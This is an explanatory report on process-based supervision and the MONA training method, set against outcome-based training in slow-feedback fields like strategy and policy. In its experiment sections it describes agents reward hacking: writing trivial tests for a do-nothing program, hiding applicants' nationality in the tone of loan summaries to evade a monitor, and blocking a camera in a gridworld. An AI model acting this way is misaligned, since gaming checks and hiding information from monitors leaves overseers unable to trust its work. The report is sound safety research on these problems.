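# Can process-based supervision of AI stay competitive where outcomes are slow?

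## What is process-based supervision, and why do slow outcomes make it attractive?

Process-based supervision trains an artificial intelligence (AI) system on judgments of its steps or plans, without waiting to see their results. Outcome-based training instead uses the measured results of the system's actions and reinforces whatever led to good ones. Both usually rely on reinforcement learning, a technique in which the system produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In process-based supervision, a grader (a person, a panel or another AI model) sets the reward by estimating how good a step is before anyone knows how it will turn out.

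Process-based supervision interests AI safety researchers because it gives an AI less to gain from scheming over many steps. But an AI that never learns from results may do its job worse than one that does, and developers may therefore avoid the method. That worry is hard to dismiss in programming or chess, where results arrive within seconds or hours. In research, corporate strategy and public policy, though, results take years, so a competitor trained on outcomes also has little to learn from for a long time.

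### One adviser, two ways to train it

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) made the case for process-based supervision on behalf of Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. One of its examples is an AI adviser for business decisions such as trades, product launches and hiring. A developer could train the adviser on business returns or another long-term metric, so that it learns to favour actions that look good in hindsight. Or the developer could train it to imitate actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly beforehand. Suppose the adviser recommends launching a product in March. Process-based training rewards that recommendation the same afternoon and never uses the sales figures, whereas outcome-based training has to wait for those figures, perhaps for two years.

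Stuhlmüller and Byun treat process-based and outcome-based supervision as ends of a spectrum. An adviser in the middle might imitate choices humans made before the outcomes were known, and use predictions of long-term metrics only to pick among options that look about equally good.

They give two arguments for staying near the process end. The first is about which abilities AI will acquire. Outcome data is easy to get for tasks like keeping people watching videos, persuading someone in a short conversation, or predicting what happens in the next half hour. It is hard or even impossible to get for multi-decade forecasts, AI policy, institutional planning, or research on making AI safe. If developers only know how to train on outcomes, AI will get good at the quick tasks first and may never get good at the slow ones. Developers can get judgments of process for both kinds of task.

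The other argument is about reward hacking. Any outcome measure is a proxy, and a capable enough system trained on it will raise its score in ways its designers would reject if they understood them. Stuhlmüller and Byun mention that a system could compromise sensors or corrupt institutions to get a high evaluation. An AI that isn't rewarded for later outcomes doesn't have this reason to interfere with them.

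The first argument depends on an unproven assumption that judgments made in advance contain information about what happens later. If they don't, the process-based adviser learns only to sound sensible. Under the second argument, the incentive to cheat is smaller but doesn't disappear, because the adviser can still learn to please the supervisor.

### Three meanings of the term

People use "process-based supervision" for at least three things, and a system can satisfy one of them while violating another.

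In work on mathematical reasoning, process-based supervision means marking each line of a solution as right or wrong instead of checking only the final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that final-answer feedback needs fewer labels if the only goal is correct answers, while feedback on the steps (or an approximation of it) helps if the reasoning must also be sound. Their rule of thumb is to train on outcomes when a reliable and complete metric exists, and on process otherwise. Unlike a slow outcome, though, the answer to a word problem is available at once, so a developer can use it together with step labels.

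Ought used the term for building a system by breaking a long task into short pieces that a human can understand and supervising each piece on its own. The standard example is a literature review. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, the system clarifies the question, searches for candidate papers, checks each for relevance, study design and risk of bias, discards those that fail and synthesises the rest. Each step has a purpose that makes sense without reference to the final score. Stuhlmüller and Byun contrast this with MuZero, a game-playing system that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi. Training tunes MuZero's three networks jointly for reward, so they need not represent anything a person could interpret, even though each appears to have its own meaning.

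*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a different version of process-based supervision. The AI writes a plan for reaching some goal, and its reward depends on whether human readers find the plan sensible and promising, never or almost never on how the plan works out. To raise its reward by cheating, the AI would have to manipulate a fairly simple event, a human reading a plan and approving it, and it would gain nothing by manipulating the much larger and messier set of events that decide whether the plan succeeds.

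Ought and Karnofsky mean different things by process-based supervision, and the difference is easy to miss. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, reports that it took him a 7,000-word comment thread to see it. He had assumed that the safety came from watching the AI's reasoning, and objected that each readable step is itself the output of a black box. He concluded that Karnofsky's version allows the black box. An AI may brainstorm for five hours in a way no human can follow and then propose sending an email, provided it had no internet access or human contact during those hours and the grader scores the proposal without first carrying it out. The method forbids passing a training signal back through a period in which the AI took real actions that had consequences. For example, a good mark on the AI's fourth proposal must not reinforce anything it did in its first three.

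This report is mainly about the third meaning, and uses "process-based supervision" in that sense from here on. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a specific training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", in which each step earns a reward only for itself and for the grader's estimate of how much it will help later. The method rewards individual steps, as the mathematics researchers do, but also bans outcome information. That ban, rather than the step-by-step rewards, raises the question of whether the method can stay competitive.

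### Why delay matters for correcting an AI

A badly behaved AI does limited harm if its developers can retrain it before the damage accumulates. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, gave this thought a mathematical form. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of the AI's decisions matters much, so that only its average behaviour over a long period counts. Suppose the AI makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ (rho) be the most that any single decision can cost, compared with the best alternative. Let k be the latency: by the time the AI makes a decision, its developers have been able to train it on everything up to k decisions earlier. The goal is then a total shortfall, relative to an AI that always does what its designers want, of order

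ρ · k · √T.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero as the AI keeps working.

For each step t, let U_t(y) be the expected value of the future if the AI outputs y now and behaves ideally afterwards. Let y_t be its actual output and y*_t the ideal one. The definition of U_t already includes ideal behaviour from step t+1 onward, so U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t). When the one-step losses U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t) are added up over all steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving exactly the difference in expected value between an ideal history and the real one. The long-run problem therefore becomes a sum of one-step problems. Online learning theory calls the total loss regret, and for convex losses, which have no local minima worse than the global one, simple gradient descent keeps it to order √T over T steps. Neural network losses are not convex,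 and Christiano argues only informally that something similar should hold for them, partly because poor optimisation would hurt well-behaved and badly behaved models alike.

Christiano's formula somewhat overstates the effect of delay. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives a regret of about √(T + total delay) over T rounds for convex losses, matching a rate known since 2015. If every piece of feedback arrives k rounds late, the total delay is about kT and the regret is about √(kT). A hundredfold increase in delay therefore multiplies the regret by about ten, whereas in Christiano's formula the factor is a hundred. The square root can be explained by splitting the rounds among k + 1 separate learners who take turns, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn. Each learner faces about T/k rounds and has a regret of about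 √(T/k), and together their regrets add up to about √(kT).

Even the milder bound guarantees little when feedback is slow. For an adviser that makes one decision a day for ten years, T is 3,650 and the worst possible loss is 3,650ρ. Ignoring constant factors, Christiano's bound is about 60ρ if feedback arrives the next day. If feedback takes five years, k is about 1,825 and his bound rises to about 110,000ρ, which is far above the worst possible loss and so guarantees nothing. The √(kT) bound is roughly 2,600ρ, or 70% of the worst case. Running a thousand copies of the adviser doesn't help, because it multiplies both k and T by a thousand and the average loss per decision depends on their ratio. These bounds cover the worst possible sequence of events, and an AI may well learn faster in practice, but it can't learn from a result before that result arrives.

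A grader's judgment arrives the same day. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses this to outline how a company might argue that an AI doing its internal research is safe. The AI works in a sealed data centre for, say, twelve hours, doing what would take a person one to two weeks. Two AI debaters argue over each of its actions, on questions such as whether it is the right next step for the research problem. The verdicts supply the reward for regular retraining during deployment, so retraining doesn't have to wait until it is known whether the research was useful. The quick verdicts keep k small, and the sealed data centre keeps ρ small.

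Process-based supervision quickly corrects an AI towards whatever the grader believes. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute the true values U_t, since the best decision may depend on hard empirical facts that produce no feedback for years. He therefore asks only that the AI do as well as the ideal one in subjective expectation, rather than on every actual course of events. An adviser would meet this standard if it recommended a sound launch that a war then ruined. It would also meet the standard if it kept making a mistake that no grader could have recognised in advance, even though a competitor trained on results might eventually stop making that mistake.

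### Measuring the loss

The competitiveness cost, or alignment tax, is the performance a developer gives up by choosing the safer training method over the strongest one. Farquhar and colleagues expect some loss almost by definition, while Byrnes thinks the tax could be infinite for very advanced systems, meaning that an AI trained with the safer method might be unable to do anything significant. Even Stuhlmüller and Byun grant that training a whole system for its end result tends to give better results on any one metric.

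The competitive disadvantage of process-based supervision in a given field should depend on how much outcome data a competitor could get, which can be limited because outcomes are slow or because they are scarce. Outcomes are slow when they become known long after the decision, and scarce when few are ever observed, whatever the delay. Waiting eventually solves the problem of slowness, but scarcity can last as long as the field exists. A bank that makes 100,000 five-year loans a year has slow outcomes, but after the first five years it gets many results every year. Presidential election results are known within days, but a campaign strategist sees only a handful in a career. Large bets on corporate strategy tend to have outcomes that are both slow and scarce.

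The comparison also depends on how good the graders are. The usual measure is predictive validity, the correlation between a judgment made in advance and the later outcome. A correlation (r) of 0 means the judgment has no linear relationship with the outcome, and 1 means it predicts the outcome perfectly.

Observed correlations often understate how well a judgment predicts outcomes, because outcomes tend to exist only for selected cases. In *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany*, 3,511 applicants sat an entrance test, but only 22.7% enrolled and produced results to compare with their scores. The weak candidates, whose failure would have supported the test, were missing. Statisticians call the resulting drop in correlation "range restriction". *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* explains that it is direct when the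 selection used the judgment itself and indirect when it used something related. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it ranks the people who passed it.

Looking only at funded projects can greatly weaken the correlation between review scores and success. Suppose a panel's scores correlate at 0.5 with eventual success across all applicants, and the panel funds the top-scoring fifth. If scores and success follow normal distributions, the correlation among funded projects is only about 0.26. Which figure matters for training an AI depends on what the grader has to compare. If the AI drafts several competent plans for the same problem, they may differ as little as the funded projects do, in which case the lower figure is the better guide.

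Correlations are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into the chance of picking the better of two options. Draw two cases at random and favour the one with the higher judgment. Wuensch (2015), in *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, gives a formula due to Dunlap (1994) for how often that case also has the better outcome, again assuming normal distributions:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians.

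| Correlation r | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

The heights of fathers and sons correlate at about 0.4 in data from 1896, so if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's.

An accuracy of 56% is nearly worthless for a single decision but looks more useful as a training signal. A grader's mistakes fall mostly on close calls, where a wrong choice does little harm, and under the same assumptions the average gain from following the grader is r times the gain from following a perfect one. A grader with r = 0.2 therefore captures, on average, a fifth of the available improvement in each comparison, and training involves many comparisons. Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to average out over the course of training.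 Systematic errors persist because the AI learns them.

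## How can an AI be trained on judgments alone?

Even if a grader marks every step in advance, an AI trained to maximise the total of its marks can still gain from scheming, because an early step can make good marks easier to get later. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA to remove that incentive.

### The two objectives

Reinforcement learning divides a task into steps. At step i the AI, which the literature calls an agent, faces a state s_i (everything about the situation that matters for what comes next), takes an action a_i and receives a reward r(s_i, a_i). An ordinary agent learns to pick the action with the highest expected value of

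r(s_i, a_i) + γ·r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ²·r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …

and so on up to the last step, T. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. All the terms after the first teach the agent to plan. If a business adviser's dull memo in January leads to a record quarter in June, training reinforces the memo, whether or not anyone understands why it worked.

Myopic optimisation drops the later terms, which is the same as setting γ to 0. With nothing in their place, the agent would have no reason to learn preparatory work that only pays off later. MONA therefore adds a forecast by the grader, and the agent maximises

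r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).

Here r^I is the immediate reward for the step, and r^A is the grader's forecast, called the approval.

Training on judgments alone takes only a small change to the training code. The agent still works through the whole task. Afterwards the developer cuts the record into single steps, treats each one as a complete task, adds the approval score for that step and runs the usual update. The approval can be slow and expensive because training doesn't have to happen while the agent works. A grader could commission a whole research project on one proposed action, as long as nobody carries out the action to see what happens.

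Farquhar and colleagues prove two results. If the approval equals the total reward that an ideal agent could still expect to collect after the step, MONA produces optimal behaviour. If it equals what a human expert would collect by taking over after the step, the MONA agent does at least as well as that expert from any starting point. This is because at each step it picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will finish the job, and the expert's own choice is always among the options. An adviser trained this way could therefore outperform the executive whose forecasts it learns from, whereas one that only imitated the executive could not. Both proofs assume that the forecasts are right, but forecasts for a product launch that takes two years to succeed or fail may well be wrong.

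### A worked example

Suppose an agent first writes a test for a program and then writes the program. A grader marks the test on sight, and the program earns a reward for passing it. The agent can write a weak test that checks one easy case, or a thorough test that its program will pass only half the time. With invented numbers, the rewards might look like this:

| | Weak test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|
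| Grader's mark for the test | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Expected reward for the program | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total, which ordinary training maximises (γ = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| What counts for the test under MONA | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training reinforces the weak test, even though the grader gave it the lower mark. MONA uses only the first-step marks, 0.6 and 0.8, so it reinforces the thorough test. At the second step, MONA trains the agent to write the best program it can for that test. The MONA agent earns a lower total reward, 1.3 against 1.6, so a developer who looked only at that total would think it was the worse agent. The ordinary agent switches to the thorough test only if γ is below 0.4, because 0.6 + 1.0γ is then less than 0.8 + 0.5γ.

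A developer could also keep ordinary training and have the grader mark weak tests more harshly. But the thorough test's mark would have to exceed the weak test's by more than 0.5, the amount that the weak test gains at the second step, so the grader would need to know about the trick and roughly how much it adds to the reward. Under MONA, the grader only has to give the thorough test a higher mark. If the grader gives the weak test the higher mark instead, MONA trains the AI to prefer the weak test too, and no later result corrects the mistake.

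### Which hacks the method removes

The weak test is half of what Farquhar and colleagues call a multi-step reward hack. This is an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and includes at least two steps that are each necessary for that reward but not sufficient. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then gives it a good rating. Multi-step hacks tend to be harder to catch because there are far more sequences of actions than single actions, an early step can undermine the checks on a later one, and a long sequence can lead into situations that no human has seen.

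The paper's Theorem 3.1 states which quantities each kind of agent has an incentive to control. It uses a causal influence diagram, a chart with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could raise its score by controlling that quantity directly. When the agent makes a single decision, it has this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the quantity, to something in the agent's objective.

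An ordinary agent's action at step i affects the state s_i, which affects s_{i+1}, and so on to the final step T. Its objective includes the rewards from all these steps, so the agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step i to step T. The MONA objective includes only the immediate reward r^I_i and the approval r^A_i for step i, which the action affects through s_i and not through any later state. A MONA agent therefore has an incentive to control s_i, r^I_i and r^A_i, but no incentive to control later states or rewards.

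The theorem formalizes Karnofsky's point that such an AI can gain by misleading its grader but not by tampering with later events. It holds only if the grader doesn't see results, since approval based on them would add a chain of arrows through the later states. It also covers only what training rewards, so an agent that picked up a long-term goal in some other way could still scheme.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) offers some independent support for blaming the sum of future rewards. It describes work that traces much of the hacking of step-by-step grading models to this sum. The proposed remedy values a step by the lowest reward still to come instead of by the total. This is milder than MONA because later rewards still affect earlier steps.

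### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial tasks, each built to contain a multi-step hack. Two of the tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models at the time, and had two steps. The MONA agent and the ordinary one received the same rewards at each step, and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

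In the coding task, the model read a Python problem written in plain English, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. A fixed copy of the model marked the tests for validity and correctness, but deliberately not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Because the model already solved such problems well, the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had room to improve its performance.

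Both agents improved at first, but after about 500 training steps the ordinary agent was cheating consistently. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote ten identical tests, all using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, its programs returned a constant. Its measured reward rose while its score on held-out tests, which played no part in training, fell. The MONA agent solved the same problem with Python's built-in sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests.

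MONA managed this with a grader that had a known blind spot. The grader marked tests only for correctness, which arguably gave even a MONA agent a slight reason to keep them simple, because simple tests are easier to get right. But the agent got no extra reward for a test that made the next step trivial.

In the loan task, the model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only that summary. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision (accept the Welsh, reject the English), while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor, again a fixed copy of the model, penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

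The ordinary agent scored far above 0.4 and rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. One Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the agent warned that her extremely low margin needed careful consideration. Swapping nationalities across the data greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the swap did not affect its score.

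Two further findings complicate the loan result. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary agent still hid it, so pressure from the monitor can't explain the hiding. The researchers suspect earlier training had already made the model unlikely to mention nationality openly. They also had an untrained copy of the model make decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in training, the copy did about as well as the agent, which means the agent had at first found something closer to a single-step hack, a slanted summary that would sway any reader. Later the agent did better than the copy, which suggests its two steps had come to rely on each other.

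Neither of these agents learned from judgments alone. In both tasks, the second step earned an immediate reward, measured by running the program against tests or comparing the decision with a label. MONA allows this because r^I can be any reward that arrives with the step. An adviser on product launches would have almost no such reward, so it would have to learn almost entirely from approval.

### A gridworld with a camera

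The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a simple game without a language model. On a 4×4 grid, an agent pushes boxes into a hole in the corner while a camera points at the hole. The agent gains a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The game ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the designers intend one box per game. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera to block its view, then push both boxes into the hole.

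The game is simple enough for the researchers to vary the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action. Training with a horizon of 1 is MONA, and training with a horizon of 50, the longest possible game, is ordinary reinforcement learning. As the approval signal, they used the reward that the intended behaviour would earn from each position, and in some runs they added random noise.

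With exact approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents trained with long horizons blocked the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports a hacking rate of 91.5% for ordinary training and 0% for MONA in the neural-network version of the game. Under MONA, an agent that began by always blocking the camera unlearned this in about as many training steps as a fresh agent needed to learn the task.

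Noisy approval made the MONA agent less reliable, but even with a lot of noise, Farquhar and colleagues could find a somewhat longer horizon at which the agent did its job without blocking the camera. Lengthening the horizon could make up for a poor grader where later rewards arrive quickly, but not where they take years, because the developer would have to wait for them. The noise was also random, whereas the more worrying errors of real graders are systematic. Very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval at all, although without approval the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

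The longest safe horizon depends on how many steps the hack takes. In a version of the game where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it started to cheat. Nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes outside a toy world.

A further experiment, in which two AI bidders competed in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried ways of colluding, such as signalling a high limit with an opening bid of 0.0001. But they settled into competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

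### Limits and later work

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, the agent can still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer from a list. The penalty on long programs discourages this but does not rule it out. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent, and they advise developers to make each step no larger than the grader can evaluate accurately. That advice is easier to follow for an agent that clicks through websites than for a strategy adviser, whose natural step may be an entire plan, long enough to mislead its reader in many ways.

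A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety either. If the first move of a multi-step hack happens to look good by itself, a MONA agent will learn it and may then exploit the position it has reached. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, but they couldn't prove that myopic training rules out any particular class of hack. They also show that looking further ahead doesn't always bring more reward. In a small decision problem they construct, an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91.

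In early 2025, MONA's creators did not recommend it for the AI systems of the day. They argued that those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could probably still notice reward hacks and patch them, so better monitoring should come first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

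Nobody appears to have published a trial of MONA on a larger language model since then. The only follow-up experiment seems to be Heath's small study of the same camera game. Research on reward hacking in general is also still limited for long tasks. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, leaves training over several turns to future work and warns that hacking may be more pronounced there. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) now provides multi-step tasks with software tools, which researchers could use to compare a MONA-trained agent with an ordinary one.

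In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report no new trial of MONA and write that most of the Google DeepMind team's work on helping weak graders supervise strong AI now goes into debate. They still hold that approval "keeps the technique competitive", because the agent has an incentive to carry out long plans whose benefits the grader can recognise and forecast. The two-step tasks were too short to test that claim. The claim also leaves out good plans that no grader would recognise, such as Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top Go players when the program AlphaGo played it in 2016.

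## What does an AI lose if it never learns from outcomes?

An AI trained only on judgments may forgo much more than the occasional Move 37. Byrnes imagines two companies, Team A and Team B. Team A must use process-based supervision, while Team B's engineers can use any method to build the most powerful AI they can. He expects Team B's AI to be far more capable once AI is advanced enough to transform the economy, even if Team A's method works exactly as intended. For the AI of 2023, which wasn't very good at learning from its mistakes, he thought process-based supervision might not reduce capability and might even increase it.

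Byrnes thinks employees who do useful work without caring about their company are a poor comparison for an AI trained with process-based supervision. Even a lazy employee cares a little about next week's meeting with the boss, and so about what happens after an email goes out. Process-based training rewards only how the email looks before anyone sends it. He compares the AI to someone who is convinced, before every email, that the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will then judge the unsent email at the gates of heaven.

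### The bolt supplier

Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The proposal may be excellent, but a grader can't tell without knowing a lot about metallurgy, aerospace engineering and the design so far. Byrnes argues that because the AI has no stake in the aeroplane, the grader has to pick this proposal out from a thousand or a million similar ones that wouldn't help, not just see that the question is sensible. He expects the project to go worse than if she had run it herself, unless each audit comes close to redoing the project up to that point.

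This may still be consistent with the proof by Farquhar and colleagues that a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert whose forecasts it learns from. The proof assumes accurate forecasts, and Byrnes doubts that a grader without the context could make them.

How much an AI loses depends on how rare useful steps are. Suppose only one of 1,000 proposals helps, and a grader's mark for it is on average two standard deviations above the others'. If marks follow normal distributions, the useful proposal gets the highest mark about 12% of the time. That is 120 times better than chance, but an AI that learned to make the top-marked proposal would still usually make a useless one. With one useful proposal among a million, the figure drops to about 0.3%. But if many proposals help to some degree, a grader who misses the best one will often pick another that is nearly as good.

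Some of the missing context is easy to supply. The grader can read the project's history. When an AI is operating a computer, Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, has recommended showing the grader the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click. The AI can also explain its proposal to the grader, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

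Even the audits that Byrnes considers impractical might be practical, because a developer only needs to audit a sample of steps. If auditing a step takes as much work as redoing everything before it, auditing one random step per project adds about half the project's work on average. This yields one training signal per project, the same number a competitor training on outcomes gets when the project succeeds or fails. The audit grades a known step, whereas the competitor has to work out which of many steps caused the result. But the auditors would need to be about as skilled as the AI, which probably means using other AI systems.

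### The laser-safety standard

Byrnes's next example is an AI trying to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distances. The AI reports that it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes to buy the American safety standard for $225. It may really be unsure, or it may know the answer and have learned that such requests earn approval. The grader can check whether she would be unsure herself, but she and the AI know different things. Byrnes concludes that training would teach the AI to seek information that a grader would expect it to need, which may not be the information it lacks.

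An AI under process-based supervision still has many ways to learn what it needs. Byrnes accepts that it may think for an hour between proposals and consult a saved copy of the internet. If its reading improves the next proposal, that proposal gets a higher mark, so training rewards the AI for finding and filling gaps in its knowledge during that hour. The developer could buy the laser standard once and add it to the library. The grader could also ask several copies of the AI the disputed question, and reject the purchase if they all confidently give the same answer.

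These remedies don't help with information that the AI can get only by acting in the world, such as by running an experiment, starting a pilot scheme or talking to customers. Research and strategy depend heavily on such actions, and some of the most valuable ones yield no information at first. A biologist who builds a microscope learns nothing about a cell until she looks through it. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) proves that a planner can go badly wrong if it scores actions only by the information they yield within a fixed number of steps.

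In their example, a planner has to answer a yes-or-no question. It can repeat an easy but unreliable test or build an instrument that answers the question conclusively. Suppose the easy test takes 1 unit of effort and is right 51% of the time. The instrument takes three stages to build, at 10 units each, and then needs a single 1-unit test, for a total of 31 units. A planner that looks only two steps ahead never starts building, because the first stage yields no information within two steps. It repeats the easy test instead, and needs about 5,600 tests to be 99% sure.

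MONA's optimisation is just as short-sighted, but its approval signal can reward the first stage of building. Hassoon and Dredze note that their result may not apply to scores that can directly reflect the value of future capabilities, including scores from a language model. The AI can therefore avoid the trap only if its grader understands what the instrument is for. They designed their example to defeat short-sighted planners, and they don't claim that real research often looks like it.

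### Move 37

After AlphaGo's game against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol, experts who had thought its Move 37 was a blunder recognised it as brilliant. Byrnes quotes experts on AlphaGo's style who said that if they had played such moves, "our teachers would slap our wrists". A grader with those teachers' instincts would have marked Move 37 down. Farquhar and colleagues agree that it would have been difficult, if not impossible, to produce the move with MONA.

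The example is weaker evidence for fields with slow outcomes. Go has a perfect measure of success, so a baffling move that wins games must be good. In business or policy, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a baffling plan that earns a high reward may be a real discovery or may exploit a flaw in the measure, and people can't always tell which. AlphaGo could also practise on an enormous number of games, but no company can try thousands of five-year strategies to see which work. An adviser trained on outcomes would therefore have few chances to discover a strategy like Move 37.

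A good explanation might have persuaded a patient grader to approve AlphaGo's move beforehand, since people understood it afterwards. But AlphaGo couldn't explain itself, and the players who came to admire the move had seen the rest of the game. Explanations also don't help when nobody can follow the reasons for a good step. Some developers who worry about hidden tricks may deliberately accept this loss, telling graders to prefer several small steps that each make sense over one correct leap that graders can't follow.

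### Stronger graders and their risks

Byrnes grants that slow, thorough, AI-assisted audits would reduce the loss, but doesn't think they would eliminate it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of possible graders. The most cautious approves a step only if it would help her finish the task herself. A less restrictive grader assumes the AI will continue the task and judges whether the step looks useful, which lets the AI attempt plans that she could evaluate but not carry out. She could also have a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a team of researchers, forecast whether the step will be useful.

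A stronger predictor will recognise more good steps, but it may also reward hacks. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that the tone of a summary gives away the applicant's nationality and forecast a high reward. The grader would then approve the summary without knowing why. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem when, instead of using the grader's judgment, they had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and used the resulting score as the approval. The MONA agent learned to encode nationality again.

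An AI trained with weak graders can learn to avoid hacking but still rarely do what was intended. In the camera game, Heath replaced the perfect approval signal with graders that had to learn what to approve. With the best of these graders, the agent never hacked but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These were small pilot runs in a toy world, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

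### Brain-like AI and language models

Byrnes's estimate of what an AI loses by never learning from outcomes assumes that advanced AI will learn roughly as a human brain does over a lifetime, building a model of the world and using rewards to learn which plans to value. He says that his view may not apply to language models, and worries that he didn't try hard enough to find counter-arguments.

The assumption matters because a brain-like learner would get much of its sense of how to run a project from its rewards, and it may never acquire that sense if those rewards reflect only how steps look. A language model has already learned something about pursuing long projects before process-based training begins, because it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including accident reports and company histories by people who knew how things had turned out. Farquhar and colleagues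 add that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted behaviour, since a model trained to predict only the next piece of text still produces coherent paragraphs.

A language model working as an agent also keeps much of its knowledge of a project in written notes, which a grader can read. This weakens the argument about missing context and, to a lesser extent, the argument about information. It does little to weaken the argument about Move 37, because human writing contains few good ideas that humans can't follow.

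### The pull of a measurable goal

Developers may abandon process-based supervision even if it works well. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought expect strong pressure to train most systems end to end, which means adjusting all the parts together to raise one final score. A developer can start with the best process-based system available and keep only the changes that raise the score, so the result can't score lower than the original. During this training, the parts stop having roles that people can understand separately. Image recognition and language processing both moved to end-to-end training, and the older structured systems now do much worse on standard tests. A developer using MONA could move in the same direction just by lengthening the optimisation horizon or letting the grader see a few results.

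This argument guarantees a better score, but a better score may not mean a better system. In the MONA coding task, the ordinary agent's measured reward rose while its programs got worse. End-to-end training also needs scores. If a strategy takes five years to succeed or fail, the developer can train only on proxies until then, such as quarterly sales or client ratings.

Ought hoped that advanced process-based systems might resist the pressure by regulating themselves. One part of such a system might propose changing some of its weights just because the change improves overall results. Another part would reject the proposal because every component must keep a clear role that makes sense without reference to the final goal. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this would protect only individual systems, and only if there is a fairly sharp line between components with clear roles and those without.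 They also thought that trouble with early advanced AI might persuade people to switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, provided somebody had already learned to build good ones.

In a comment on their post, Ivan Vendrov asked why anyone maintaining such a system would include that rule, given the pressure to train it for the outcome. He thought process-based systems were more likely to win on cost. A firm could train one network to turn camera images directly into the movements of a robot arm. Or it could combine a general vision network with a general movement network, and spread the cost of training them over many products. Reusing networks may keep systems modular, but it gives the firm no reason to ignore outcomes, since it could train each network on them.

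### A choice that is still open

In an online discussion in 2025, Shah disputed that AI safety researchers had once agreed to avoid outcome-based training. He recalled perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind, out of thousands, who favoured process-based training for safety reasons. Many people at OpenAI had preferred outcome-based training, also for safety, because grading a model's written reasoning might teach it to hide what it was thinking. Shah didn't object to outcome-based training on short tasks with checkable answers. He cared much more about the choice for long, fuzzy tasks, where he saw signs that developers would use outcomes too but didn't consider the matter settled.

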